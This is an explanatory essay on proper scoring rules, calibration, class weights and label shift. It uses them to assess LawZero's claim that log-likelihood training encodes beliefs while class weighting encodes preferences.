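# When a training loss encodes preferences rather than beliefs

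## What losses, beliefs and preferences are

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) states that a classifier trained on log-likelihood has no goals, but a classifier with double weight on one class has a preference. The paper, written for LawZero, a research organisation that is trying to build a highly intelligent AI system with no desires of its own, thus draws the line between believing and wanting inside the training formula. This claim can be tested, because statisticians and decision theorists have worked out in some detail which outputs such formulas favour.

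A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a patient's scan, and assigns a probability to each of several classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Engineers train it on examples whose class they already know. They compute a *loss*, a number that grows as the program's probabilities fit the known classes worse, and repeatedly adjust the program's parameters to reduce it. A class weight is a number that multiplies the loss on every example of one class. Doubling the weight on tumours makes a poor prediction on a tumour scan count twice as much.

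### Losses and honest reports

Take the case with two outcomes, Y = 1 (tumour) and Y = 0 (none). A forecaster states p as the probability of Y = 1 and afterwards pays L(p, 1) or L(p, 0), depending on what the outcome was. If her belief is q, then her *expected loss* is the average of the two payments, weighted by that belief:

expected loss = q·L(p, 1) + (1 − q)·L(p, 0)

Here, "belief" means only a probability assigned to an outcome given some input, so the word can apply to a program.

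The log loss is −log p when Y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when Y = 0, so a confident miss is very expensive. Minimising it is the same thing as maximising likelihood, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out, and LawZero's first classifier is therefore a log-loss classifier. What should the forecaster report? Her expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p works out as

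(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at p = q. With a belief of 0.7 and natural logarithms, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.611, while an underconfident report of 0.5 gives 0.693 and an overconfident report of 0.9 gives 0.765.

The result holds for any number of outcomes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) calls −log of an outcome's stated probability the "surprise" at that outcome. By Gibbs' inequality, average surprise is lowest when the stated distribution is the one the outcomes come from. Any other stated distribution adds a positive amount, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The first stage of training a language model uses this loss on each next word or word-fragment, and so pushes the model towards the distribution of human writing.

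A loss is *strictly proper* if its expected value is lowest only when the report equals the belief. Many sensible-looking losses are not strictly proper, including absolute error, the distance between the report p and the outcome Y. If a forecaster's belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30, so she minimises her expected loss by reporting more certainty than she has. Squared error, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. Its expected value is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the belief, and only the first term depends on the report. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly, and credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,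 and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs are reversed but the theory is otherwise the same.

A neural network can be called honest only figuratively, because it has no private opinion to compare with its report. In training, q stands for the actual probability of the class given the input, in the population that supplied the examples. Waghmare and Ziegel give the theorem that extends the result to this setting. A loss is strictly proper exactly when its average over the population is lowest for the predictor that outputs the true conditional probability, and for no other (ignoring inputs that almost never occur).

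Even that predictor incurs some loss. The *Bayes risk*, written H(q), is the lowest expected loss attainable at belief q. For the Brier score it is q(1 − q); for the log loss it is the Shannon entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Both are zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at q = 0.5. The forecaster cannot bring the expected loss below H(q) by changing the report, but can lower H(q) itself by learning something that moves q towards 0 or 1.

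### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Strict propriety concerns a single report and a single belief, while calibration compares many reports with what happened. A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability v that it issues, the event occurs in a fraction v of the cases that received v. For example, it rains on 60 percent of the days with a 60 percent forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) writes this condition as E[y | p(x) = v] = v, with the expectation taken over a specified distribution. Calibration depends on that distribution, so the same forecasting method may be calibrated for Manchester and badly miscalibrated for Madrid.

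A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster says "50 percent" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the general proof. If a predictor ignores its input and always forecasts the base rate, the cases sharing that forecast are the whole population, where the frequency of the event is the base rate by definition. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone who assigns each of a hundred cardinals a 1 percent chance of becoming Pope. One of the hundred does become Pope, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

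In a finite sample, a constant forecast can look better calibrated than an honest one. Honest forecasts take many values, with few cases at each, so the observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by chance. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on all earlier calibration measures, replacing the true probabilities with their average never raises the measured error and sometimes lowers it.

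A strictly proper loss does distinguish the two forecasters. Suppose the chance of rain is 90 percent on half the days and 10 percent on the other half. One forecaster always says 50 percent, while the other knows which days are which and says 90 or 10 percent accordingly. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average log loss of 0.693 and the second has 0.325. A low log loss is therefore evidence of knowledge in a way that good calibration alone is not.

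### Utility and the cost threshold

Whether rain is bad depends on an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude: an agent who prefers A to B considers A more desirable or choice-worthy. A *utility* is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability given the act times its utility. The standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

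The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, her ranking of the outcomes and her belief about rain stay the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she leaves it. Her choice changes because it depends on how much she minds getting wet, which a ranking doesn't capture.

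For yes-or-no decisions the calculation boils down to a threshold. Let a false alarm cost c_FP and a missed case cost c_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. At belief q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)·c_FP, since it goes wrong only if there was no case, and holding back has an expected cost of q·c_FN. Acting is at least as good when q·c_FN ≥ (1 − q)·c_FP, which rearranges to

q ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

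If a missed tumour is twice as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a tumour probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 1/2. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both doesn't change it.

A doctor may order a biopsy while thinking the patient is probably healthy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats this as the essence of cost-sensitive decisions and illustrates it with credit cards. Suppose a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one, loses the full amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2 percent on an honest sale. It should then refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 4 percent, and a $100 purchase once it passes about 15 percent. If the bank believes the probability is 10 percent for both,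 it should refuse the $1,000 purchase and approve the $100 one.

Good decisions depend on whether forecasts are calibrated and on how well they distinguish one day from another. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) assigns a loss of 3 to being without an umbrella in the rain and a loss of 1 to carrying one on a dry day, so the threshold for carrying it is a 0.25 probability of rain. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated at each value they take, no other threshold gives higher realized utility over the whole run of days. But the size of the loss also depends on how informative the forecasts are. Someone who hears "50 percent" every morning always carries the umbrella and loses 0.5 a day on average. Someone who hears "90 percent" on half the days and "10 percent" on the rest carries it only on the 90 percent days and loses 0.2 a day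 on average. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the same point about base-rate forecasts, which may be perfectly calibrated and still useless for fitting actions to circumstances.

Simeone shows that a decision-maker who maximises expected utility needs nothing from an observation except the probabilities it supports, so one forecast can serve both a farmer who wants rain and a cyclist who does not. Elkan likewise advised learning the probabilities from the data as given, then applying the costs to them. Doubling a class weight instead introduces the cost during training.

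### Three questions about a loss

Arguments about whether a loss makes a model want something tend to run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

You can tell what a loss rewards from its formula. Doubling the weight on tumours changes the loss on a tumour scan from −log p to −2 log p and leaves the loss on a healthy scan unchanged.

Suppose there is unlimited data and the predictor can give any probability to any input. The ideal minimiser of plain log loss then outputs q. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a general formula for class weights, which for the doubled loss comes to 2q/(1 + q). A belief of q = 1/3 therefore becomes an output of 1/2. Since 1/3 was the threshold when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the doubled weight has moved that threshold to 1/2, where a user who doesn't know how bad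 each error is would probably put the cutoff anyway.

Only experiments, or theorems that make assumptions about training, can show what a trained network does. Real networks have finite data and limited capacity, and training stops before reaching an ideal solution. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that a network is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower its loss on fresh data. Training on a proper loss does not guarantee this condition. Höltgen notes that modern, heavily over-parameterised models in particular have needed explicit correction after training. However, the 2023 paper predicts that models trained on massive datasets will come close to meeting the condition, because their losses on training data and fresh data are almost the same.

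Even correct outputs would not show why the network produces them. Levine warns that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores its actions, often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when it is used in conditions unlike those of its training. A classifier is much simpler than such an agent, so the warning may apply only in part. But it is still a reason not to infer a model's aims directly from its training formula, whether or not that formula seems neutral. LawZero's claim makes this kind of inference, because the reason Fornasiere and colleagues give for the neutrality of log-likelihood is about the learning objective, while the conclusion is about the classifier.

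There are four main ways to read the doubled weight. LawZero holds that log loss encodes a belief and the extra weight encodes a preference. A statistician may answer that the weighted loss also encodes a belief, but about a different population in which the favoured class is more common (a difference known as label shift). Others hold that every loss, including log loss, favours some decisions over others, so the unweighted classifier was never neutral. The most sceptical view is that nobody can separate a system's probabilities from its utilities by observing its behaviour, since a low threshold for acting and a high estimate of the danger may lead to the same action.

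## The view that log loss states a belief and extra weight states a preference

LawZero's reading of the doubled weight comes from a wider account of what makes a system an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Intelligence* is the efficient gathering and use of knowledge. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to have preferences about the environment and favour behaviour that fits them. They expect that removing any one pillar makes a system much less dangerous, and they want to keep intelligence. Their planned system has an estimator, which only gives probabilities, and a separate generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments. The generator may be biased as long as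 the estimator that checks it is neutral, so the plan depends heavily on whether a network can learn probabilities without also learning preferences.

Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another", other things being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, and an engineer could have built it to lose. On their view, a goal must be chosen over some plausible alternative, such as its opposite. They see no such choice in the log-likelihood objective, which they call "a natural consequence of making observations". Doubling the weight on tumours does involve a choice, since someone could have doubled the weight on healthy scans instead.

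Two qualifiers narrow the claim. First, the classifier has a preference when double the weight is "artificially" placed on a class. If a hospital sees two tumour scans for every healthy one, plain log loss also gives tumours twice the total influence, but that ratio comes from the hospital's patients, not the engineer. Second, a language model that has learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor "relative to its training corpus", though instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily give it goals. People choose what goes into a corpus. A model trained on one newspaper's archive predicts that newspaper's sentences, including their slant, and log loss does not change that slant. LawZero therefore claims neutrality only for the step from data to model, and handles the data separately by rewriting the training text so that claims carry their sources.

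Log loss stays the same if you swap the names of the two classes and replace p with 1 − p. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) calls any loss with this property symmetric. The doubled loss is not symmetric, because the swap moves the factor of 2 to the other class.

Even so, the doubled weight fits LawZero's definition less well than the chess engine does. A perfect prediction on a tumour scan has zero loss with or without the extra weight, so the doubled loss ranks errors rather than ranking tumours above or below health. Errors become outcomes in the environment only when somebody acts on the classifier's output and a poor prediction leads to a missed tumour or a needless biopsy. The "preference" is best understood as how many times worse one of those mistakes is than the other.

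### Why log loss might be special

If cases are independent, the probability that a classifier gives to a whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities it gives to each label. Log loss is the negative logarithm of this product, divided by the number of cases. Painsky and Wornell (2018) explain in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* that maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make the data most probable. Every case enters the product once, so nobody has to choose how much a tumour counts. Doubling the weight on the tumour class squares the factor for each tumour scan, as though the hospital had recorded every tumour twice.

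Log loss also measures data compression. An ideal code gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. If 70 percent of scans show tumours, the best code needs 0.88 bits per label on average, while a code designed for a 50 percent rate needs 1 bit. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, considers it an advantage of log loss that it can be read directly in terms of probabilities and bits, which other strictly proper losses cannot. Du also shows that log loss ranks forecasts of a continuous quantity the same way after a smooth change of scale, such as from a storm's wind speed to its energy. The change multiplies both forecasters' densities at the observed value by the same factor, so the difference between their log losses doesn't change. The other strictly proper losses that Du considers may reverse the ranking.

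Another argument for this view is that log loss is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose a scan could show a tumour, a cyst or nothing, and it shows a cyst. Two forecasters each gave the cyst a probability of 0.6, but one put the remaining 0.4 on a tumour and the other split it evenly between a tumour and nothing. Both have a log loss of 0.51. Their Brier scores, summed over the three classes, are 0.32 and 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on how they divided probability among outcomes that did not occur. If a loss should follow from observations alone, as LawZero suggests, this dependence looks like a defect.

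Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the theorem, which goes back to Bernardo in 1979. With more than two outcomes, a loss that depends only on the outcome x and its stated probability p(x) is proper if and only if it has the form

a(x) − λ ln p(x), with λ > 0

The reasoning is short if the loss is smooth. Write f_x(p) for the loss when x happens. At the forecaster's best report, the product of her belief in an outcome and the slope of its loss must be the same for every outcome, or she could gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. Propriety requires the best report to be her belief q, so for any two outcomes

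q_x · f′_x(q_x) = q_y · f′_y(q_y)

When there is a third outcome whose probability can adjust to keep the total at 1, q_y can vary while q_x stays fixed. Both sides must therefore equal a constant, −λ. So the slope f′ is −λ/q, and integrating it gives the logarithm.

This is probably the best support for LawZero's split. The coefficient λ must be the same for all outcomes, and a class weight is a λ that differs between them. The additive term a(x) can differ freely. A forecaster who must pay a fine of 100 whenever there is a tumour has reason to dislike tumours, but her best report is still her belief, provided that the report doesn't influence whether there is a tumour. A loss can therefore contain a preference between outcomes that doesn't affect the forecasts.

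The theorem doesn't cover a yes-or-no classifier. With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every loss is local and, as Gans notes, locality doesn't single out one proper loss. Reid and Williamson show that a differentiable loss is still proper when −L′(p, 1)/(1 − p) and L′(p, 0)/p are equal and never negative, where L′ is the slope in the reported probability p. Many losses meet this condition, including some very lopsided ones. One example is a loss of 2p³ when there is no tumour and 1 − 3p² + 2p³ when there is one. A fully confident false alarm has a loss of 2 and a fully confident miss a loss of 1. But if the probability of a tumour is q, the expected loss has slope 6p(p − q), so the best report is exactly q. This loss breaks the symmetry between the classes, as the doubled weight does, but its minimiser reports an undistorted belief. If LawZero's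 criterion applies to the formula of the loss, it rules out a loss that elicits honest probabilities, so it works better as a test of the outputs.

For two classes, the case for log loss needs a different argument. Painsky and Wornell prove that, up to a constant factor, a forecaster's *regret* (the amount by which her expected loss exceeds the Bayes risk) is at least as large under log loss as under any smooth, proper and convex loss. Someone who doesn't know how others will judge her forecasts can therefore limit her regret under all of these losses by minimising log loss. Minimising another loss may not limit her regret under log loss, especially for rare events. If an event has a 1 percent chance and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000, her regret is about 0.0001 under the Brier score but 0.036 under log loss.

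Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, gives a related result for infinite sequences of forecasts. He calls a method optimal if its total loss stays within a fixed distance of the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time. Any method that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under every computable proper loss that meets a technical condition called mixability, including the Brier score, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if an event never happens and a forecaster gives it a probability proportional to t^−0.6 on day t, her total Brier score stays finite but her total log loss grows without limit. Vovk shows that this difference between the losses disappears if forecasts must stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

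Reporting q also minimises the Brier score, so none of this shows that log loss states a belief any more than the Brier score does. Some of the reasons for preferring log loss are practical. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) builds its theory on log loss because it is the main loss for training deep networks and analytically elegant, as well as proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes the old criticism that log loss is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Du points out that strictly proper losses can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose that a second forecaster gives the 1 percent event a probability of 3 percent. Her regret is about four times that of the 1-in-10,000 forecaster under the Brier score, but about a quarter of it under log loss. Both losses are honest in the sense that interests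 LawZero, so honesty in that sense is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### Losses as clashes between beliefs

Richardson, one of the LawZero paper's two lead authors, had already offered a principled way to make that choice in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022). Richardson argues that people should choose a model of their situation and let the loss follow from it, because they can ask whether a model is accurate, a question that hardly applies to a loss. The models are networks of probability distributions, each with a number for how much confidence the modeller has in it. Unlike most such networks, they may contain beliefs that contradict one another.

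Richardson measures the contradiction by considering every possible joint distribution over the variables. For each one, he adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences from it to the stated beliefs, each multiplied by the confidence in that belief. The *inconsistency* of the model is the lowest total. Suppose you give a tumour a probability of 0.7 and then learn for certain that there is one. Only a distribution with all its probability on "tumour" is consistent with that fact, and its divergence from your forecast is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If there turns out to be no tumour, the inconsistency is −log 0.3, or 1.20. Log loss is therefore the inconsistency between your forecast and what you observed.

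The construction also applies to whole data sets and to other losses. If the modeller has complete confidence in the data set, the predictor's inconsistency with it is the average log loss over the data, minus a constant that the predictor can't affect. If the predictor and the labels both carry Gaussian noise of unit variance, the inconsistency is half the mean squared error. Adding a Gaussian prior over the model's parameters produces L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large parameters, and the strength of the penalty is the confidence in the prior. If the predictor and the true labelling are both fixed functions, the inconsistency is the negative logarithm of the accuracy, because they can be reconciled only by discarding the cases on which they differ. Someone who holds that log loss merely expresses beliefs can therefore point to an explicit list of the beliefs that generate it.

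Richardson also examines a weighted log loss, in which an engineer with partly corrupted data and a simulator multiplies the loss on each data point by the probability the simulator gives it. If the data and the simulator agree that the chance of a tumour is 0.7, 0.7 would seem to be the right output, but the predictor that minimises this loss outputs 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, because its output is proportional to the square of the probability. Richardson shows that no model containing just the data, the simulator and the predictor has this loss as its ordinary inconsistency. A class weight also multiplies the loss, but by a fixed number for each class instead of the simulator's probability. His result doesn't cover class weights, but it suggests why a weight might seem foreign to a model made only of beliefs.

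Richardson can derive any cost as an inconsistency, which is a problem for this view. He adds a true-or-false variable T, sets the probability that T is true to e^(−c) when the outcome has cost c, and declares T to be true, so that costly outcomes conflict with a "fact". With absolute confidence in the predictor's distribution, the inconsistency equals the expected cost. Richardson admits that this takes "unsavory modeling choices", and T does look like a trick. But it means that deriving a loss from a probabilistic model doesn't by itself show that the loss encodes beliefs rather than preferences. That depends on whether the model is a natural one, which readers also have to judge when they apply LawZero's term "artificially".

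If the confidence in the predictor's distribution is 1 instead of infinite, the best compromise multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(−c), where c is the outcome's cost, and rescales. If "no tumour" has a cost of ln 2 and "tumour" a cost of zero, the probability of "no tumour" is halved before rescaling. A belief of 1/3 in a tumour then becomes 1/2, as it does under the doubled class weight. This supports LawZero, because the weighted classifier's output is what you get when you mix a cost into a belief. In a person, we would call this wishful thinking. But the wish would be for a tumour, and the engineer doesn't want one. She doubled the weight because she dreaded missing one. Even if a distorted probability does express a preference, you can't tell from it whose preference it is or what it is for.

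### What the best output reveals

A more concrete test of the split is to ask what an observer could learn from the output that minimises each commonly used loss. As before, this assumes a predictor that can give any output for any input.

Reid and Williamson supply the tool. Let v be the output, which need not be a probability. At the best output the expected loss is flat, so q·L′(v, 1) + (1 − q)·L′(v, 0) = 0, and solving for the belief gives

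q = L′(v, 0) / (L′(v, 0) − L′(v, 1))

If each belief has its own output, this formula recovers the belief from the output. Reid and Williamson use the term *proper composite loss* for a proper loss combined with an invertible change of scale, called a link. The exponential loss used in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, is e^(−v) for a positive case and e^v for a negative one, where v is the output. For a belief of 0.90, the best output is 1.10. Nobody would call this output overconfident, because it isn't a probability. The formula converts it back to 0.90. For the doubled class weight, the formula gives q = v/(2 − v).

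The table shows the best output of each loss for a two-class problem. The last three rows assume that q is above 1/2.

| Loss | Best output at belief q | At q = 0.90 | Can you recover q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | q | 0.90 | Yes, directly |
| Brier score | q | 0.90 | Yes, directly |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.9q + 0.05 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | no simple formula | 0.69 | Yes |
| Double weight on this class | 2q/(1 + q) | 0.95 | Yes |
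| Hinge loss | +1 | +1 | No |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | No |
| Accuracy | anything above 1/2 | anything above 1/2 | No |

Label smoothing changes the labels but not the loss. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, sets the target to 1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class and ε/K for every other class, where K is the number of classes and ε is the smoothing rate. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a scan showing a tumour is labelled "95 percent tumour". The best prediction under log loss is the average label, (1 − ε)q + ε/K, where q is the believed probability of the class. A belief of 0.90 therefore becomes a prediction of 0.86, and certainty becomes 0.95. Anyone who knows ε can recover q by subtracting ε/K and dividing by 1 − ε. Engineers use label smoothing to prevent overconfidence and protect networks against wrong labels. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them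 with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes the effect as smoothing the true conditional distribution that the model is learning.

*Focal loss* multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct class. With γ = 2, an example that the network already gets right with 90 percent confidence counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, so training concentrates on the hard cases. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the best output under focal loss always ranks the most likely class first, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two classes its outputs are always underconfident, except at 0, 1/2 and 1. With many classes they can also be overconfident. To undo the distortion, you divide each output v by

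φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) · v · ln v

and rescale the results to sum to one. Applied to an output of 0.69 at γ = 2, this returns a belief of about 0.90.

On an artificial problem with three classes and known true probabilities, small networks trained with focal loss picked the right class but were underconfident. Temperature scaling, the standard remedy, which adjusts a single number after training, left a large error, and the correction formula removed almost all of it. On real images, the correction greatly improved calibration for photographs of house numbers but made it worse, under standard training, for CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. It also worked less well with larger networks and smaller data sets, which fits the paper's explanation that those networks had overfitted and never reached the ideal minimiser. An overconfident network trained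 with an underconfident loss may even end up roughly calibrated by accident. The true probabilities are therefore recoverable from the ideal minimiser, but a real network can fall well short of it.

The losses in the last three rows destroy information that no formula can restore. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − yv), with the classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1. For outputs between −1 and +1, its expected value is 1 − (2q − 1)v, which is linear in v, so the best output is +1 whenever q is above 1/2, and beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same output. Reid and Williamson reach the same conclusion using smooth losses that approach the hinge. As these losses sharpen, the probabilities recovered from all but extreme outputs move toward 1/2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues confirm that hinge loss has no counterpart to their correction.

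Absolute error, which led the forecaster with a belief of 0.7 to report 1, fails for a similar reason. Its expected value equals the chance of a mismatch if the predictor draws its answer at random, saying "tumour" with probability p, so the best report puts all the probability on the likelier class. Richardson finds the same pattern when a predictor is penalised for each drawn label, since the best predictor puts all its probability on the label with the lowest expected penalty. Accuracy allows any output on the right side of 1/2, but that output reveals no more about the predictor's belief.

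These three losses all treat the two classes alike, so LawZero's criterion does not rule them out. But an observer learns less about the belief from their outputs than from the output of the loss with a doubled class weight, which LawZero regards as encoding a preference. An observer who knows the weight can recover the exact belief from the weighted output.

### Miscalibration and preference are different faults

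Label smoothing and focal loss both yield wrong probabilities, but neither favours a class. The symmetry test, applied to the map from belief to output, shows this. Label smoothing of 0.1 turns a belief of 0.90 in either a tumour or health into 0.86 and leaves a belief of 1/2 unchanged. Focal loss also shrinks beliefs in both classes equally towards 1/2, but more strongly. By contrast, doubling the weight on tumours turns a belief of 0.90 in a tumour into 0.95, a belief of 0.90 in health into 0.82, and an even belief into a 2/3 probability of a tumour.

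Gans uses strict propriety as the formal meaning of "preference-free". This is sound as a guarantee about the best report, since a strictly proper loss rules out any distortion there. But it is a poor test of whether a loss contains a preference, because label smoothing and focal loss fail it without favouring either class. If an auditor found that a classifier's 86 percent forecasts came true 90 percent of the time, she would have found a fault, but she would need to compare errors in the two directions before she had reason to suspect that someone had favoured one outcome.

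The two faults interact when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a doctor considers a missed tumour twice as bad as a needless biopsy, so she correctly sets her threshold at a tumour probability of 1/3. If her classifier was trained with label smoothing and she takes its outputs at face value, she orders biopsies once the true probability reaches 0.31, which makes little difference. With focal loss at γ = 2, an output of 1/3 corresponds to a belief of only about 0.135. She would be acting as though a missed tumour were more than six times as bad as a needless biopsy, although neither she nor the engineer thinks so and the loss treats the two classes identically. Converting the outputs back to beliefs before applying the threshold would restore the ratio she intended.

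## The view that a reweighted loss states a belief about another population

A classifier trained with double weight on tumours overstates the chance of a tumour at the hospital that supplied its scans. At another hospital, where tumours are more common, the same outputs could be exactly right. A statistician can therefore describe the doubled weight as a belief about a different group of patients, without mentioning preferences.

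### What weights do to the best output

Suppose an engineer multiplies the loss on each example by a positive weight w(x, y), which may depend on the input x, the label y or both. Let q(y|x) be the true probability of label y given input x. At a single input, the expected weighted loss of a report p is

Σ_y q(y|x) · w(x, y) · L(p, y)

Write Z(x) for the average weight at that input, Σ_y w(x, y) · q(y|x). It doesn't depend on the report, so dividing the expected loss by Z(x) leaves the best report unchanged. After the division, the number in front of each L(p, y) is

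r(y|x) = w(x, y) · q(y|x) / Z(x)

These numbers are never negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. The expression is therefore the ordinary expected loss of a forecaster whose belief is r. If L is strictly proper, her only best report is r. The proof uses no other property of L, so doubling a class weight has the same effect on the best output under the Brier score as under log loss.

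The result r is a *tilted distribution*, in which each probability is multiplied by a weight and then rescaled so that the total is one. A weight that depends only on the input cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and Z(x), so r differs from the original distribution only if the weights differ between labels at the same input. If the engineer doubles the weight on every scan of a patient over 70, whatever the scan shows, the best output for each scan stays the same, though a network of limited capacity might fit the older patients better at the expense of the younger ones.

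The result also holds for continuous quantities such as inflation. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit this version to Gneiting and Ranjan and use it to explain why the public often admires the wrong forecasters. Newspapers tend to judge forecasts after a disaster, which amounts to putting zero weight on every ordinary day. In a simulation with outcomes of standard deviation 1, one forecaster knew the true distribution of each outcome, while an "extremist" shifted the same forecasts upwards by 2.5. Over all cases, the extremist had an average log loss of 5.90, against 1.22 for the first forecaster. Over the top 5 percent of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with 1.88 against 2.30. Judging forecasts only on disasters in effect scores them for a world where only disasters happen, and always predicting disaster would be correct there.

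Lerch and colleagues also describe weighted losses that remain proper. One of them, for weights between 0 and 1, is

−w(y) log p(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − Σ_z w(z) p(z))

If tumours have a weight of 1 and healthy scans a weight of 1/2, the same two-to-one ratio as before, the formula reduces to plain log loss plus a constant ½ ln 2 for every healthy scan. The constant doesn't depend on the report, so the best output is again the undistorted belief. With two classes, this repair removes the effect of the doubled weight altogether.

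### Three readings of the doubled weight

With two classes, the tilt is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of a tumour divided by the probability of no tumour. Doubling the tumour weight doubles the odds. A belief of 0.20 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4, so the output is 0.33. A belief of 0.50 has odds of 1 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so the output is 0.67.

The weighted classifier's outputs would be correct at a hospital where tumours are more common. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a tumour, and a second has the same patients, except that each tumour patient appears twice. The second hospital has 200 tumours among 1,100 patients, or 18.2 percent. Among 100 scans at the first hospital that each have a 20 percent chance of showing a tumour, on average 20 show one and 80 do not. At the second hospital, the same group has 40 scans with a tumour and 80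 without, so one third show a tumour, which is exactly the probability the weighted classifier outputs. The same arithmetic works for every group, so the outputs are perfectly calibrated at the second hospital. Tumour scans look the same at both hospitals, as do healthy scans, so the hospitals differ only in how common the classes are. This difference is called label shift.

Elkan proved the general rule for moving a correct probability from a population with base rate b to one with base rate b′. In odds, it is

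new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Here the base-rate odds go from 1/9 to 2/9, so the multiplier is 2.

The outputs also work as decisions at the first hospital. Since the doubled weight turns a belief of 1/3 into an output of 1/2, a cut-off of 1/2 suits a doctor who considers a missed tumour twice as bad as a needless biopsy. Elkan gives a recipe for arranging this with a learner whose cut-off is p₀ when the user wants a cut-off of p*. The engineer multiplies the number of negative examples by

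[p*/(1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

For p* = 1/3 and p₀ = 1/2, the factor is 1/2, and halving the healthy scans has the same effect on the ideal output as doubling the tumour scans. The engineer can reweight, duplicate or delete examples, as long as the mix within each class stays the same.

The same function can therefore be read as a distorted belief about the first hospital, a correct belief about the second, or, with a cut-off of 1/2, a cost-sensitive decision rule for the first. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) noticed this ambiguity in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, when they derived a formula for converting weighted outputs back into probabilities. Their formula is mathematically equivalent to an older one for correcting for resampled training data, but they hold that the two solve "fundamentally different problems", since the older formula replaces a wrong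 base rate and theirs removes an exaggeration that the loss rewarded.

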